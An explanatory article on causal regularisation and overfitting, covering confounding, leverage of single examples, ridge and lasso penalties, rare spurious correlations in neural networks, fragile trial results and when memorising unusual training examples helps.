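# Causal regularisation and the false conclusions models draw from unusual training examples

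## What do overfitting, confounding and regularisation mean?

In statistics and machine learning, regularisation is any addition to a model's training that favours some solutions over others. It is usually a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the model from following its training examples too closely. Statisticians introduced such penalties to get better predictions from limited data. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have used these penalties, or related methods, to bring models closer to the real effects of causes, so that the models correctly predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the inputs. This is called causal regularisation.

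The two uses concern two different errors. A model can give an unusual training example too much weight and so learn an association that appears in the sample only by chance. It can also learn a real association between two things, one that any amount of new data would confirm, even though neither causes the other. The word "overfitting" sometimes covers both errors.

### Training error and held-out error

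A predictive model is a rule that takes inputs, such as a patient's age or the pixels of an image, and returns a guess at an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a letter of the alphabet. Training adjusts the rule until its guesses come close to the known outcomes of a set of examples. The average error on those examples, called the training error, is a poor guide to how accurate the rule will be on new ones. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes an extreme case from character recognition, in which a rule stores every training image with its correct letter and returns "1" for any other image. This rule has zero training error but is useless for recognising new images.

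Statistical overfitting means fitting the chance variations in a finite sample, so that the error is higher on new data from the same source. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that a model too crude for its task already does badly on its training data, but nobody can recognise an overfitted model from its training performance alone. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside before training and measure the error on those, called the held-out error. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh illustrate overfitting with curves drawn through a handful of points. A quadratic is too inflexible to follow them, while a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten adjustable coefficients and can pass exactly through any ten points with different inputs, swings up and down between them. With ten thousand points, the same polynomial would have far less freedom to do so. Statistical overfitting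 characteristically fades as the data grow, because chance variations average out.

### Linear regression, ridge and lasso

Most of the theory of causal regularisation concerns linear regression, which predicts the outcome y as a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on (x·w for short, with everything measured from its average). The weights w are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. Ridge and lasso regression add a penalty:

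- least squares: minimise the sum of (y − x·w)²
- ridge: minimise the sum of (y − x·w)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)
- lasso: minimise the sum of (y − x·w)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The number λ is the penalty strength. When λ is zero, both methods are ordinary least squares, and as λ grows, they shrink the coefficients towards zero.

For a model with a single input, let S be the sum of x² over the examples and T the sum of xy, with T positive. Least squares gives the coefficient w = T/S, ridge gives T/(S + λ), and lasso gives (T − λ/2)/S, or zero once λ/2 reaches T. If T is 20 and S is 10, the least-squares coefficient is 2. A penalty of λ = 10 lowers it to 1 under ridge and 1.5 under lasso. At λ = 40, the ridge coefficient is still 0.4, but the lasso coefficient is zero, which removes the input from the model.

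The ridge formula has two consequences that matter for causal questions. An input that hardly varies has a small S, so ridge shrinks its coefficient the most. S also grows with the number of examples, so the effect of a fixed λ fades as data accumulate, as it should for a remedy for small samples.

Ridge and lasso also behave differently when inputs overlap. Suppose two inputs are exact copies and share a total weight of 1. The ridge penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The lasso penalty is the same for every split, so the whole weight may land on either copy. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, use this case to show that lasso can keep an input with no causal effect and drop the real cause.

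The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation. One divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four of them with a given λ, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. One then picks the λ with the lowest average held-out error, so cross-validation selects only for good prediction on new cases from the same source. Because this choice has used the held-out data, the Edinburgh notes recommend a further test set, not used in any decision, for the final report.

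### Observing and setting an input

A model can predict well in this way and still be completely wrong about causes. In a familiar example mentioned in *Causal Regularization* (Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues, 2017), people who drink red wine have fewer heart attacks, but people of high social status tend to drink more wine and also live in other ways that protect the heart. Social status is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the input and the outcome that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

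Suppose half of a population is well-off and has a 5% risk of a heart attack, while the other half has a 10% risk. Suppose also that 80% of the well-off drink wine, compared with 20% of the rest, and that wine has no effect on the risk. Then 6% of the drinkers and 9% of the abstainers will have a heart attack. A model that predicts these rates will be accurate for this population, including new people drawn from it. But if a government made everyone drink wine, or made everyone abstain, the rate would be 7.5% in either case.

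Setting an input from outside in this way is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) to distinguish "the risk of someone whom we make drink" from "the risk of someone whom we see drinking". A randomised trial is a literal intervention, in which a coin toss decides who drinks, so social status no longer influences the input. If the confounder has been recorded, a simpler method is to compare drinkers with abstainers of the same status, which shows no difference. Most work on causal regularisation addresses the harder case, where nobody has measured the confounder.

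In a linear model, the outcome is y = x·a + e, where a holds the causal coefficients and e is everything else that affects y. With enough data, least squares finds a if e is unrelated to the inputs. If a confounder makes e move together with x, least squares finds a + g instead, where g is a bias that more data does not remove. With one input, g is the covariance of x and e divided by the variance of x. In the wine example, a is 0 and g is −3 percentage points, so the regression gives a coefficient of −3 percentage points even though wine has no effect.

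Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, give exact expressions for the two kinds of error that follow. For any candidate coefficients b, and for inputs that the experimenter sets in the same proportions in which they occur naturally,

- error when predicting from observed inputs = average of (x·(b − a − g))² + a constant
- error when predicting the result of interventions = average of (x·(b − a))² + another constant

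The minimum of the upper expression is a + g, and that of the lower one is a. A researcher who used a large held-out set to compare the true causal coefficients with the regression's would therefore reject the true ones as the worse model. In the wine example, the true figure of 7.5% for everyone predicts held-out data less accurately than the confounded fit's 6% and 9%.

### Outliers and spurious correlations

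An outlier is a training example whose inputs or label are unusual compared with the rest. In a study where everybody else drinks up to two glasses a day, a participant who drinks ten is an outlier in the inputs. A healthy thirty-year-old with a heart attack is an outlier in the label. The definition covers both recording errors and correct records of rare cases. An example whose inputs are far from the rest has high leverage, meaning that its position lets it pull the fitted model towards itself. The ten-glass drinker may determine the slope almost alone in a study of ten participants, but has much less influence among ten thousand ordinary ones. A larger sample does not dilute unusual records that keep arriving at a steady rate, because they are part of the data source. If those records also share a hidden cause, the problem becomes one of confounding.

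"Spurious correlation" is a looser term. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) start from its meaning in statistics, a non-causal association that arises by chance or through a third variable. In their first example, the phase of the moon may happen to correlate with air quality in a small sample, and a new sample corrects this. In their second, the tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon governs both. A new sample will not remove this correlation, and one could predict the tide fairly well from the light. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, also covers both coincidence and confounding. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) reserve the term for confounding and complain that the term has no coherent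 meaning in standard statistics, which cannot distinguish a spurious association from any other.

Machine-learning researchers seldom use either definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. The rest judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on unseen data, resembled what a human would use, or did social harm. A reader who sees that a method "removes spurious correlations" therefore learns little about which error it removes.

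### What people mean by overfitting

Overfitting also has more than one meaning. *What is overfitting?*, an abstract in the philosophy of science, separates two basic ones: a large gap between training error and test error, and the existence of a simpler model that generalises better. A very large model may reproduce noisy training data without any error, which leaves a wide gap, and still predict better than simpler models, so it overfits only in the first sense. *Understanding overfitting* (Suzen, 2017) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who defines the word by comparison with a simpler model. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (2020) defines it as memorising examples along with their noisy or irrelevant features.

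*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, uses the word even more broadly. It warns that complex models have more capacity to "overfit spurious correlations", and retells the legend of an army model for recognising tanks. The photographs with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned to classify them by the sky. The guide says regularisation and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) can help. By the definition given above, this is not statistical overfitting, because the model would also have passed a test on held-out photographs from the same days, which would have had the same skies. Training on more pictures from those days would only have strengthened the connection between the sky and the tanks.

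Causal overfitting is a better name for the mistake of reading an association that holds in the training distribution as a causal effect. The error comes from how the data arose rather than from the sample size, so more data of the same kind do not remove it, and a held-out set of the same kind does not reveal it. Janzing (2019) argues in *Causal Regularization* that a penalty meant for small samples still helps under certain strong assumptions, because g can behave just like the error that a small sample produces. The main question about causal regularisation is how widely that argument applies.

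### Several methods under one name

Causal regularisation, in the broadest sense, is regularisation chosen to reduce error about the effects of interventions instead of error on held-out data. The term is used for several quite different methods, and three of the papers have it as their main title.

Janzing uses the ordinary ridge or lasso penalty but keeps it even when the data are unlimited, where a statistician would let it shrink to zero. His method needs only the inputs and the outcome, but it relies on assumptions about how the confounding arose. Bahadori and colleagues change the penalty itself to λ(c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + …), where each c is the estimated probability that the corresponding input is not a cause. The less likely an input is to be a cause, the more strongly the penalty pushes its coefficient towards zero. The method therefore depends on the quality of those estimates, which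 come from a separate classifier.

*Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022) penalises differences in error between two environments, meaning data gathered under two sets of conditions, rather than the size of coefficients. It adds λ times the difference between the two errors to the pooled error, so a model whose error hardly changes between environments receives a small penalty. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026), the newest work in this line, drops several of the earlier assumptions. It also distinguishes predictions that stay stable when conditions change from coefficients that can be interpreted causally. The causal interpretation requires further conditions.

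In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) use "causal regularisation" as a collective name for methods that use additional variables to reduce confounding when they cannot eliminate it. They distinguish these methods from Janzing's use of common penalties, which they consider more ambitious. They themselves use data augmentation to reduce confounding.

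λ multiplies something different in each method, so a result about one does not carry over to another. Janzing calls cross-validation pointless for choosing his penalty, while Kania and Wit prove that it is adequate for theirs. Both are right, because Kania and Wit have data from a second environment and Janzing does not. These methods all target confounding or a change of conditions, not the single unusual example that ordinary regularisation has always had to deal with.

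## How can one unusual example teach a model something false?

A single training example can mislead a model because its inputs are unlike any others in the data, or because its outcome is extreme enough to outweigh thousands of ordinary cases. Both effects occur in linear regression, where simple arithmetic is enough to calculate their size and how much a penalty reduces them.

### Leverage

The leverage of a training example measures how strongly its own outcome determines the model's prediction for it. If someone raised the recorded outcome by one unit and refitted the model, the prediction for that example would rise by exactly the leverage, a number between 0 and 1. For least squares with one input and a constant term,

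- leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S

where n is the number of examples, x̄ is the average input and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all examples. With several inputs, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the table of inputs with one row per example.

The ten-glass drinker might be in a study of ten people where three of the others drink nothing, three drink one glass and three drink two. The average is then 1.9 glasses, S is 78.9, and the ten-glass drinker has a leverage of 0.93. A 10-point error in that person's recorded blood pressure would move the fitted line by 9.3 points at ten glasses. If there were ten thousand other participants with the same mix of drinking habits, the leverage would be about 0.01.

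High leverage also makes an odd outcome hard to notice. In least squares, a model's error on a training example equals (1 − leverage) times the error it would make on that example if trained without it. If the line fitted to the other nine participants missed the heavy drinker by 30 points, the line fitted to all ten would miss by only 2. Anyone looking for outliers among the largest errors would overlook this person.

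Leverage reaches its maximum of 1 when an example has a feature that no other example has. Suppose a hospital fits a model to 1,000 patients to predict how many days they will stay, and only one of them takes a certain herbal supplement. The model has an input that is 1 for her and 0 for everybody else. The average of this input is 1/n and its S is 1 − 1/n, so her leverage is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)²/(1 − 1/n), which is 1. Her leverage is still 1 if the model has other inputs. The supplement's coefficient affects only her prediction, so least squares can fit the other coefficients to the remaining 999 patients and then set the supplement's coefficient so that her predicted stay exactly matches her actual stay.

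If she stayed five days longer than the model would otherwise have predicted, the fitted model attributes all five days to the supplement. But she may have caught an infection, or a clerk may have mistyped her discharge date. Held-out data may not reveal the error. If nobody in the held-out set takes the supplement, its coefficient doesn't affect the test error. If one patient in a thousand takes it and it has no real effect, the false coefficient adds 5²/1,000, or 0.025, to the average squared error, which would be hard to see if ordinary predictions miss by two or three days.

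### What a penalty does to one example

Ridge regression charges for the supplement's coefficient w as well as for the patient's miss. With the other coefficients held fixed, which is nearly right in a large sample, it minimises

- (5 − w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 5/(1 + λ). The coefficient is 5 without a penalty, 2.5 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 4.

If k patients take the supplement and stay an average of m days longer than predicted, the sum contains k misses but still only one penalty. The coefficient becomes km/(k + λ). With m = 5 and λ = 1, it is 3.3 days for two patients, 4.5 for ten and 4.95 for a hundred.

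Ridge shrinks the supplement's estimated effect whether or not the supplement is to blame. If the supplement does prolong the stay by five days, perhaps by interfering with a common drug, ridge at λ = 1 still halves the estimate to 2.5. The penalty therefore halves the error when the supplement is harmless, but creates an error of 2.5 days when the effect is real. The best penalty strength depends on how often rare features matter. In the textbook case, the true effects of such features vary around zero with variance τ² and individual outcomes scatter with variance σ², which makes the average error smallest at λ = σ²/τ². A strong penalty therefore suits fields in which rare features seldom have effects, while in other fields a model predicts better if it memorises its unusual examples.

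### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, apply the ridge calculation to combinations of inputs. They first replace the inputs by their principal components, which are weighted combinations that do not correlate with one another in the training data. This leaves the sum of squared weights as it was, so the ridge problem splits into a separate one for each component. If z is an example's value on one component, measured from its average, the ridge formula for a single input gives

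- w = (sum of zy)/(sum of z² + λ) = covariance/(variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the outcome divided by its variance, so if the variance is small, even a slight covariance produces a large weight. In a sample of n examples, chance alone gives a component unrelated to the outcome a covariance of about σ_z σ_y/√n, where σ_z and σ_y are the standard deviations of the component and the outcome. Its typical weight is therefore about σ_y/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

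With a hundred examples and an outcome whose standard deviation is 1, a component unrelated to the outcome gets a weight of about 0.1 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if its standard deviation is 0.01. A ridge penalty of λ = 10 reduces the weight of 0.1 only to 0.09, but reduces the weight of 10 to 0.01.

The weight of 10 has little effect on predictions for the training data, where the component typically moves by 0.01 and so changes the prediction by 0.1. But if somebody sets the component to 1, far outside its usual range, the prediction changes by 10 while the outcome does not change. In low-variance directions, a model's errors about interventions can therefore be far larger than its errors about new cases from the same source.

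The supplement is an extreme case. Its variance is about 1/n and its covariance with the unexplained days is about 5/n, so the formula again gives (5/n)/(1/n + λ/n) = 5/(1 + λ).

Emneby and colleagues tested their argument on Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Using 8,000 prompts, they regressed people's years of birth on the 4,096 numbers that describe the model's internal state at one layer just after it reads a person's name. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with the year of birth was within three standard errors of zero. Least squares still produced a direction with a variance of only 0.02. When the researchers copied one person's value along that direction into the model's state for another person, the predicted decade of birth came no closer to the first person's than it was without the intervention. Copying the value along a ridge regression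 direction with a variance of 3.8 roughly halved the error.

Least squares also did worse on new names. Its squared error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on held-out data, while ridge's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. The researchers chose the ridge penalty based on its results in the interventions, so that comparison somewhat favours ridge. They claim only that ridge removes one known source of error, not that it always finds the direction a model uses.

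### Rare patterns in neural networks

An unusual example often differs from the rest in many inputs, like a photograph with a watermark spread over hundreds of pixels. Let P be the sum of the squares of these differences, and let the outcome again be off by 5. Ridge spreads the weight over the pixels in proportion to their differences, so the whole pattern shifts the prediction by 5P/(P + λ). With a penalty of λ = 1, the supplement, which has P = 1, keeps half its effect, while a pattern with P = 100 keeps 99%.

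Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples a neural network needs to learn such a pattern. They used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothes), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles), with 50,000. In each experiment they picked a class, such as the digit zero, added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images, and trained a network on the altered set. Some patterns were small marks, and others were random noise over the whole image. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points.

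With the strongest noise pattern, this share rose significantly in all six combinations of collection and class when the number of altered images went from zero to three. In some cases, one altered image out of 60,000 was enough. Networks learned a pattern more easily the more it changed the images, as the formula for linear models suggests. The correlation between the size of a pattern and the strength of the learned association was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the collection. On CIFAR10, the networks did not learn a small mark from a few examples. Networks with more parameters were not consistently more susceptible.

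A rise of 10 points in a probability may not change the predicted class, and strong artificial noise is an easy cue to learn. The researchers therefore also tried natural cues, using NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and setting, such as autumn or grass. They removed all training photographs with one setting and put back a few that showed a single kind of object. They wanted to know whether the network would, for example, classify a bear in autumn as an airplane if all its autumn training photographs showed airplanes. Ten photographs produced a statistically significant effect of this kind in five of nine trials.

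Learning to associate a pattern with a class is statistical overfitting if the pattern appeared in that class's pictures by chance, but causal overfitting if something caused it to appear there, such as a clerk scanning all the zeros on the one machine that adds a watermark.

An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, because accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10 across all the networks. The problem appeared when Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from the other classes. Strong noise lowered accuracy on these images even in networks trained without it, so part of the loss does not come from a learned association. But accuracy fell further once 10 to 100 training images, or about 0.02% to 0.2% of the data, contained the pattern.

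The model also leaked information about which altered images were in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. When only a few images carried the pattern, these guesses were generally more accurate for those images than for others. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier rated other pictures with pink backgrounds as more likely to show Blair, so an outsider could infer that the original picture was in the training set.

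The researchers tried to remedy this with an L2 penalty, the neural-network counterpart of ridge, and with random noise added to the input images. For a linear model, the two are nearly equivalent, because fresh noise of variance s² in every input adds ns²w² to the sum of squared errors on average, which is a ridge penalty with λ = ns². At a suitable strength, both methods weakened the networks' response to the pattern and raised accuracy on images that carried it, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Neither removed the association completely. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each training step, did not reduce it without lowering accuracy.

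Deleting the altered images afterwards did not remove the association either. The researchers trained the networks without those images for 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training, and the association was about as strong as before. This can happen in a linear model, for example, because a feature's weight no longer affects the training error once no example has that feature. Unpenalised training therefore leaves the weight unchanged, whereas a penalty would at least shrink it gradually.

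### Conclusions that depend on a few observations

An extreme outcome can do as much damage as an unusual input. For least squares with one input, removing an example lowers the coefficient by

- (x − x̄) × miss/(S × (1 − leverage))

where the miss is the outcome minus the prediction. A very large miss can therefore make up for an ordinary input.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) use an approximation of this kind to find the observations on which a published result depends most. Trying every combination would take too long, since there are more than a billion ways to drop four of 400 observations. Instead, they estimate each observation's influence separately, pick those with the largest influence in one direction, and rerun the original analysis without them to check the answer.

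They applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households), each in a different country. The trials compare the business profits of households that received better access to loans with those of households that did not.

| Country | Estimated effect on profit (standard error) | Households to remove to reverse the sign | Households to remove for a significant effect of the opposite sign |
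|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households, but removing just one of them changes the sign of its result. In the full data, access to loans appears to lower profits by 4.55 dollars a fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, whereas without that household it appears to raise them by 0.40 dollars. Removing the 15 most influential households gives an estimated gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

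The decisive household shifted the estimate because its profit was extreme, and its leverage had almost nothing to do with it. The only input is whether a household was in the group with better access, so if the groups were about equal in size, every household has a leverage of 2/n, or roughly 0.0001. To shift the estimate by almost 5 dollars, the decisive household's profit must then have differed from its group's average by about 40,000 dollars a fortnight.

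All seven estimates were statistically non-significant, so a change of sign does not contradict a firm finding. The Oregon Medicaid experiment is more troubling because its original results were significant. In 2008, the state held a lottery for places in its public health insurance programme, and a year later the winners reported better health on all seven measures that Broderick and colleagues examined. Removing between 0.3% and 1.2% of the roughly 22,000 respondents reverses the sign of each effect. For five of the seven, removing 1% or less produces a significant effect in the opposite direction.

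Random assignment rules out confounding in these studies, so their fragility comes from noise. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this fragility does not fade as the sample grows. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but removing the most influential 1% of a sample shifts the estimate by about the same amount at any sample size. If the influences follow a normal distribution, the shift is about 0.027 times the noise, measured as the spread of the prediction errors divided by the spread of the input. An effect becomes statistically significant at 1.96/√n times the noise, which is smaller than the shift once n exceeds about 5,400. Above that sample size, dropping a well-chosen 1% can reverse the sign of a barely significant effect.

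That is a worst case, because someone who knows the outcomes has to choose which data to drop. Losing the same amount of data at random would hardly change the result. Broderick and colleagues advise readers to be more cautious in applying fragile results to other populations, not to discard them. Some results were much more robust. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, one would have to remove 6.6% of the poor households to reverse the estimated effect on their consumption in the last period.

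A ridge penalty would not have prevented the reversals in the microcredit trials. With a single input, ridge divides the same sum of products as least squares, but by a larger number, so the two coefficients always have the same sign. More elaborate regularisation did not prevent reversals either. Broderick and colleagues examined a Bayesian model of all seven trials that allows for very large profits and losses and pulls the countries' estimates towards one another. Removing 9 of about 35,000 households made its estimate of the effect on positive profits non-significant, and removing 74 reversed the sign.

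### Robust losses and trimming

Statisticians also have methods for handling outliers. A robust loss gives large misses less weight than least squares does. The Huber loss, for example, equals the squared miss up to a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it, so a household that is off by 40,000 dollars affects the estimate no more than one off by δ. Trimming leaves out the most extreme examples. A researcher may exclude incomes above some limit beforehand, or fit the model only to the examples with the smallest misses.

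These methods are most useful when the inputs are ordinary and the outcomes extreme. By themselves, they don't help with an example that has a leverage of 1. Once the model has attributed five days to the supplement, it predicts the outcome of the patient who took it exactly. A robust loss then has no error to down-weight, and trimming the examples with the largest errors leaves her in the data. Trimming the examples with unusual inputs would remove her, but the hospital would then have no information about the supplement.

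A robust loss can still help when combined with a penalty. The table shows the supplement's coefficient when one or more patients take it and each stays five days longer than predicted, with λ = 1 and a Huber threshold of one day.

| Patients taking the supplement | Least squares | Ridge | Ridge with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
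| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A single odd case now moves the prediction by only one day, while four or more cases that agree have the same effect as under ridge alone. If the supplement really adds five days, the first patient's record will produce a larger underestimate than before.

Removing extreme values does not guarantee a stable result either. The original Progresa researchers also studied better-off households in the same villages, and excluded those with very high consumption in case they distorted the estimate. In each of the two later periods, Broderick and colleagues could make the effect on this group non-significant by removing only three of the remaining households. They found similar fragility in normally distributed simulated data without outliers when the effect was small compared with the noise.

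The extreme cases may also be what a study is trying to measure. If microcredit lets a few households build highly profitable businesses and changes little for the rest, almost all of the average gain comes from those few. A robust estimate would be close to zero, which is about right for a typical household but too low for the average that a lender or government may care about.

These methods also can't distinguish a mistyped discharge date from the first recorded case of a dangerous drug interaction. Both would appear in the data as the same inputs with the same extra five days, so any rule that uses only those numbers has to treat them alike. The hospital would have to check the patient's file or wait for a second patient who takes the supplement.

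## When does memorising unusual examples help, and when does it hurt?

If the hospital cannot check the patient's file, the cautious choice is to give her record very little influence on the model. The usual advice against overfitting is to treat every training example that departs from the general pattern with the same caution. Yet neural networks often fit almost all their training examples, including mislabelled ones, and still predict new cases well. With some data they have to do this to reach the best accuracy, but with other data, memorising the exceptions keeps them from learning the rule that would have explained those exceptions.

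### Interpolation and double descent

A model interpolates when its training error is zero. Many networks have enough adjustable parameters to interpolate almost any labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in which a network trained by standard methods reached over 90% accuracy on its training data even though the labels were completely random. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network must have memorised them.

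As a model gains this capacity, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data.

Least squares shows why. Suppose a researcher has n = 100 examples and d inputs that are normally distributed, equally variable and unrelated to the outcome. With more inputs than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution, which is also where ridge regression ends up as λ approaches zero. If the outcome has variance σ², the useless inputs add the following to the average squared error on new cases:

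- with fewer inputs than examples: σ² × d/(n − d − 1)
- with more inputs than examples: σ² × n/(d − n − 1)

| Number of inputs | Extra error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains that near the double descent peak, the fit has to pass through every noisy label with the fewest possible degrees of freedom, which makes its predictions extremely sensitive to the noise. With thousands of inputs, the fit is spread across many small coefficients. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that double descent emerges strongly when some training labels are wrong.

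### When fitting noise does little harm

A model also needs inputs that are useful. Suppose one useful input joins d irrelevant ones, each with a small variance s², and d is much larger than n. With S and T again standing for the sums of x² and xy for the useful input, the minimum-norm solution gives it a coefficient of approximately

- w = T/(S + ds²)

This is the ridge formula with λ = ds². The irrelevant inputs fit whatever the useful input leaves unexplained, so the training error is zero. On new cases, they add an error of about σ² × n/d.

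With 100 examples, one useful input of variance 1, and 10,000 irrelevant inputs of variance 0.0001 each, S is about 100 and ds² is 1. The useful coefficient shrinks by about 1%, and the memorised noise adds about 1% of σ² to the error. The model reproduces all 100 noisy outcomes exactly and still predicts about as well as a regression on the useful input alone.

Fitting noise therefore does little harm here if the irrelevant directions far outnumber the examples and their total variance is small compared with the useful signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) worked out general conditions of this kind, and its title gave the phenomenon its usual name. These conditions don't contradict classical statistics. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the classical guarantees assume either a simple class of models or an algorithm that gives up some fit for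 simplicity, and an interpolating network satisfies neither assumption.

The conditions for benign overfitting are demanding. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples, although a fixed number of dimensions is often more realistic. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that even in linear regression with standard inputs, the minimum-norm solution generally has extra error that doesn't vanish as dimensions are added. Theorems showing that overfitting is benign also need assumptions about how the outcome depends on the inputs.

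Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated interpolation on outliers with 50 training examples and up to several thousand inputs, 20 of them useful. He corrupted between 10% and 50% of the examples by adding 100 to the outcome or to a tenth of the inputs, and measured the error on clean data. With enough inputs, plain minimum-norm least squares predicted better than robust methods such as the Huber loss. But in one of his designs, all inputs are independent and have the same variance. With 2,000 such inputs, the interpolator keeps on average only 50/2,000, or 2.5%, of each true coefficient, so beating the robust methods there doesn't mean that it found the real relationship.

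### Why rare cases may need memorising

Benign overfitting means only that memorising can be harmless. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) object that a suitably penalised model does equally well under the same conditions, so there is no reason to interpolate. Feldman's earlier paper had proposed a reason to do so.

Most collections of images or text contain a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones. A collection of bird pictures, for example, may show some species from a particular angle only once. Feldman assumes that a model cannot reliably classify such a subgroup until it has seen at least one member. If a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, its only training example is worth memorising because similar cases will keep appearing. If the subgroup is far rarer than that, memorising the example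 barely improves accuracy. Nobody can tell from one example how common its subgroup is, so an algorithm has to memorise the useless examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

He calculates how much accuracy a model would lose by refusing to memorise, using 50,000 subgroups and n = 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only member of their subgroup in the data. A subgroup that appears exactly once has an average frequency of 0.47/n, so a model that ignored all of these examples would have to guess on 0.47 × 17%, or 8%, of future cases. With ten equally common classes, it would guess a tenth of those correctly, so its accuracy would fall by about 7 percentage points. The best possible algorithm already has an error of about 15%, because many subgroups don't appear in the data at all.

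The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one from its subgroup and its label is more likely to be right than any other, memorising it is the best policy, even though some such labels will be wrong. If the subgroup has many other members, the model can learn the correct label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Feldman also gave memorisation a definition that applies to any training method:

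- memorisation of an example = probability of classifying it correctly when it is in the training set − the same probability when it is left out

The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example. Computing these values directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), each on a random 70% sample of the data. For each training example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

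About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images, which included outliers and mislabelled pictures, therefore helped test accuracy more than random images did.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples. Most of the affected test images (1,298 of 1,462 in ImageNet and 774 of 888 in CIFAR-100) depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

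Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Some of the benefit of memorising the influential images is an artefact, because pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of those showed similar objects in separate photographs.

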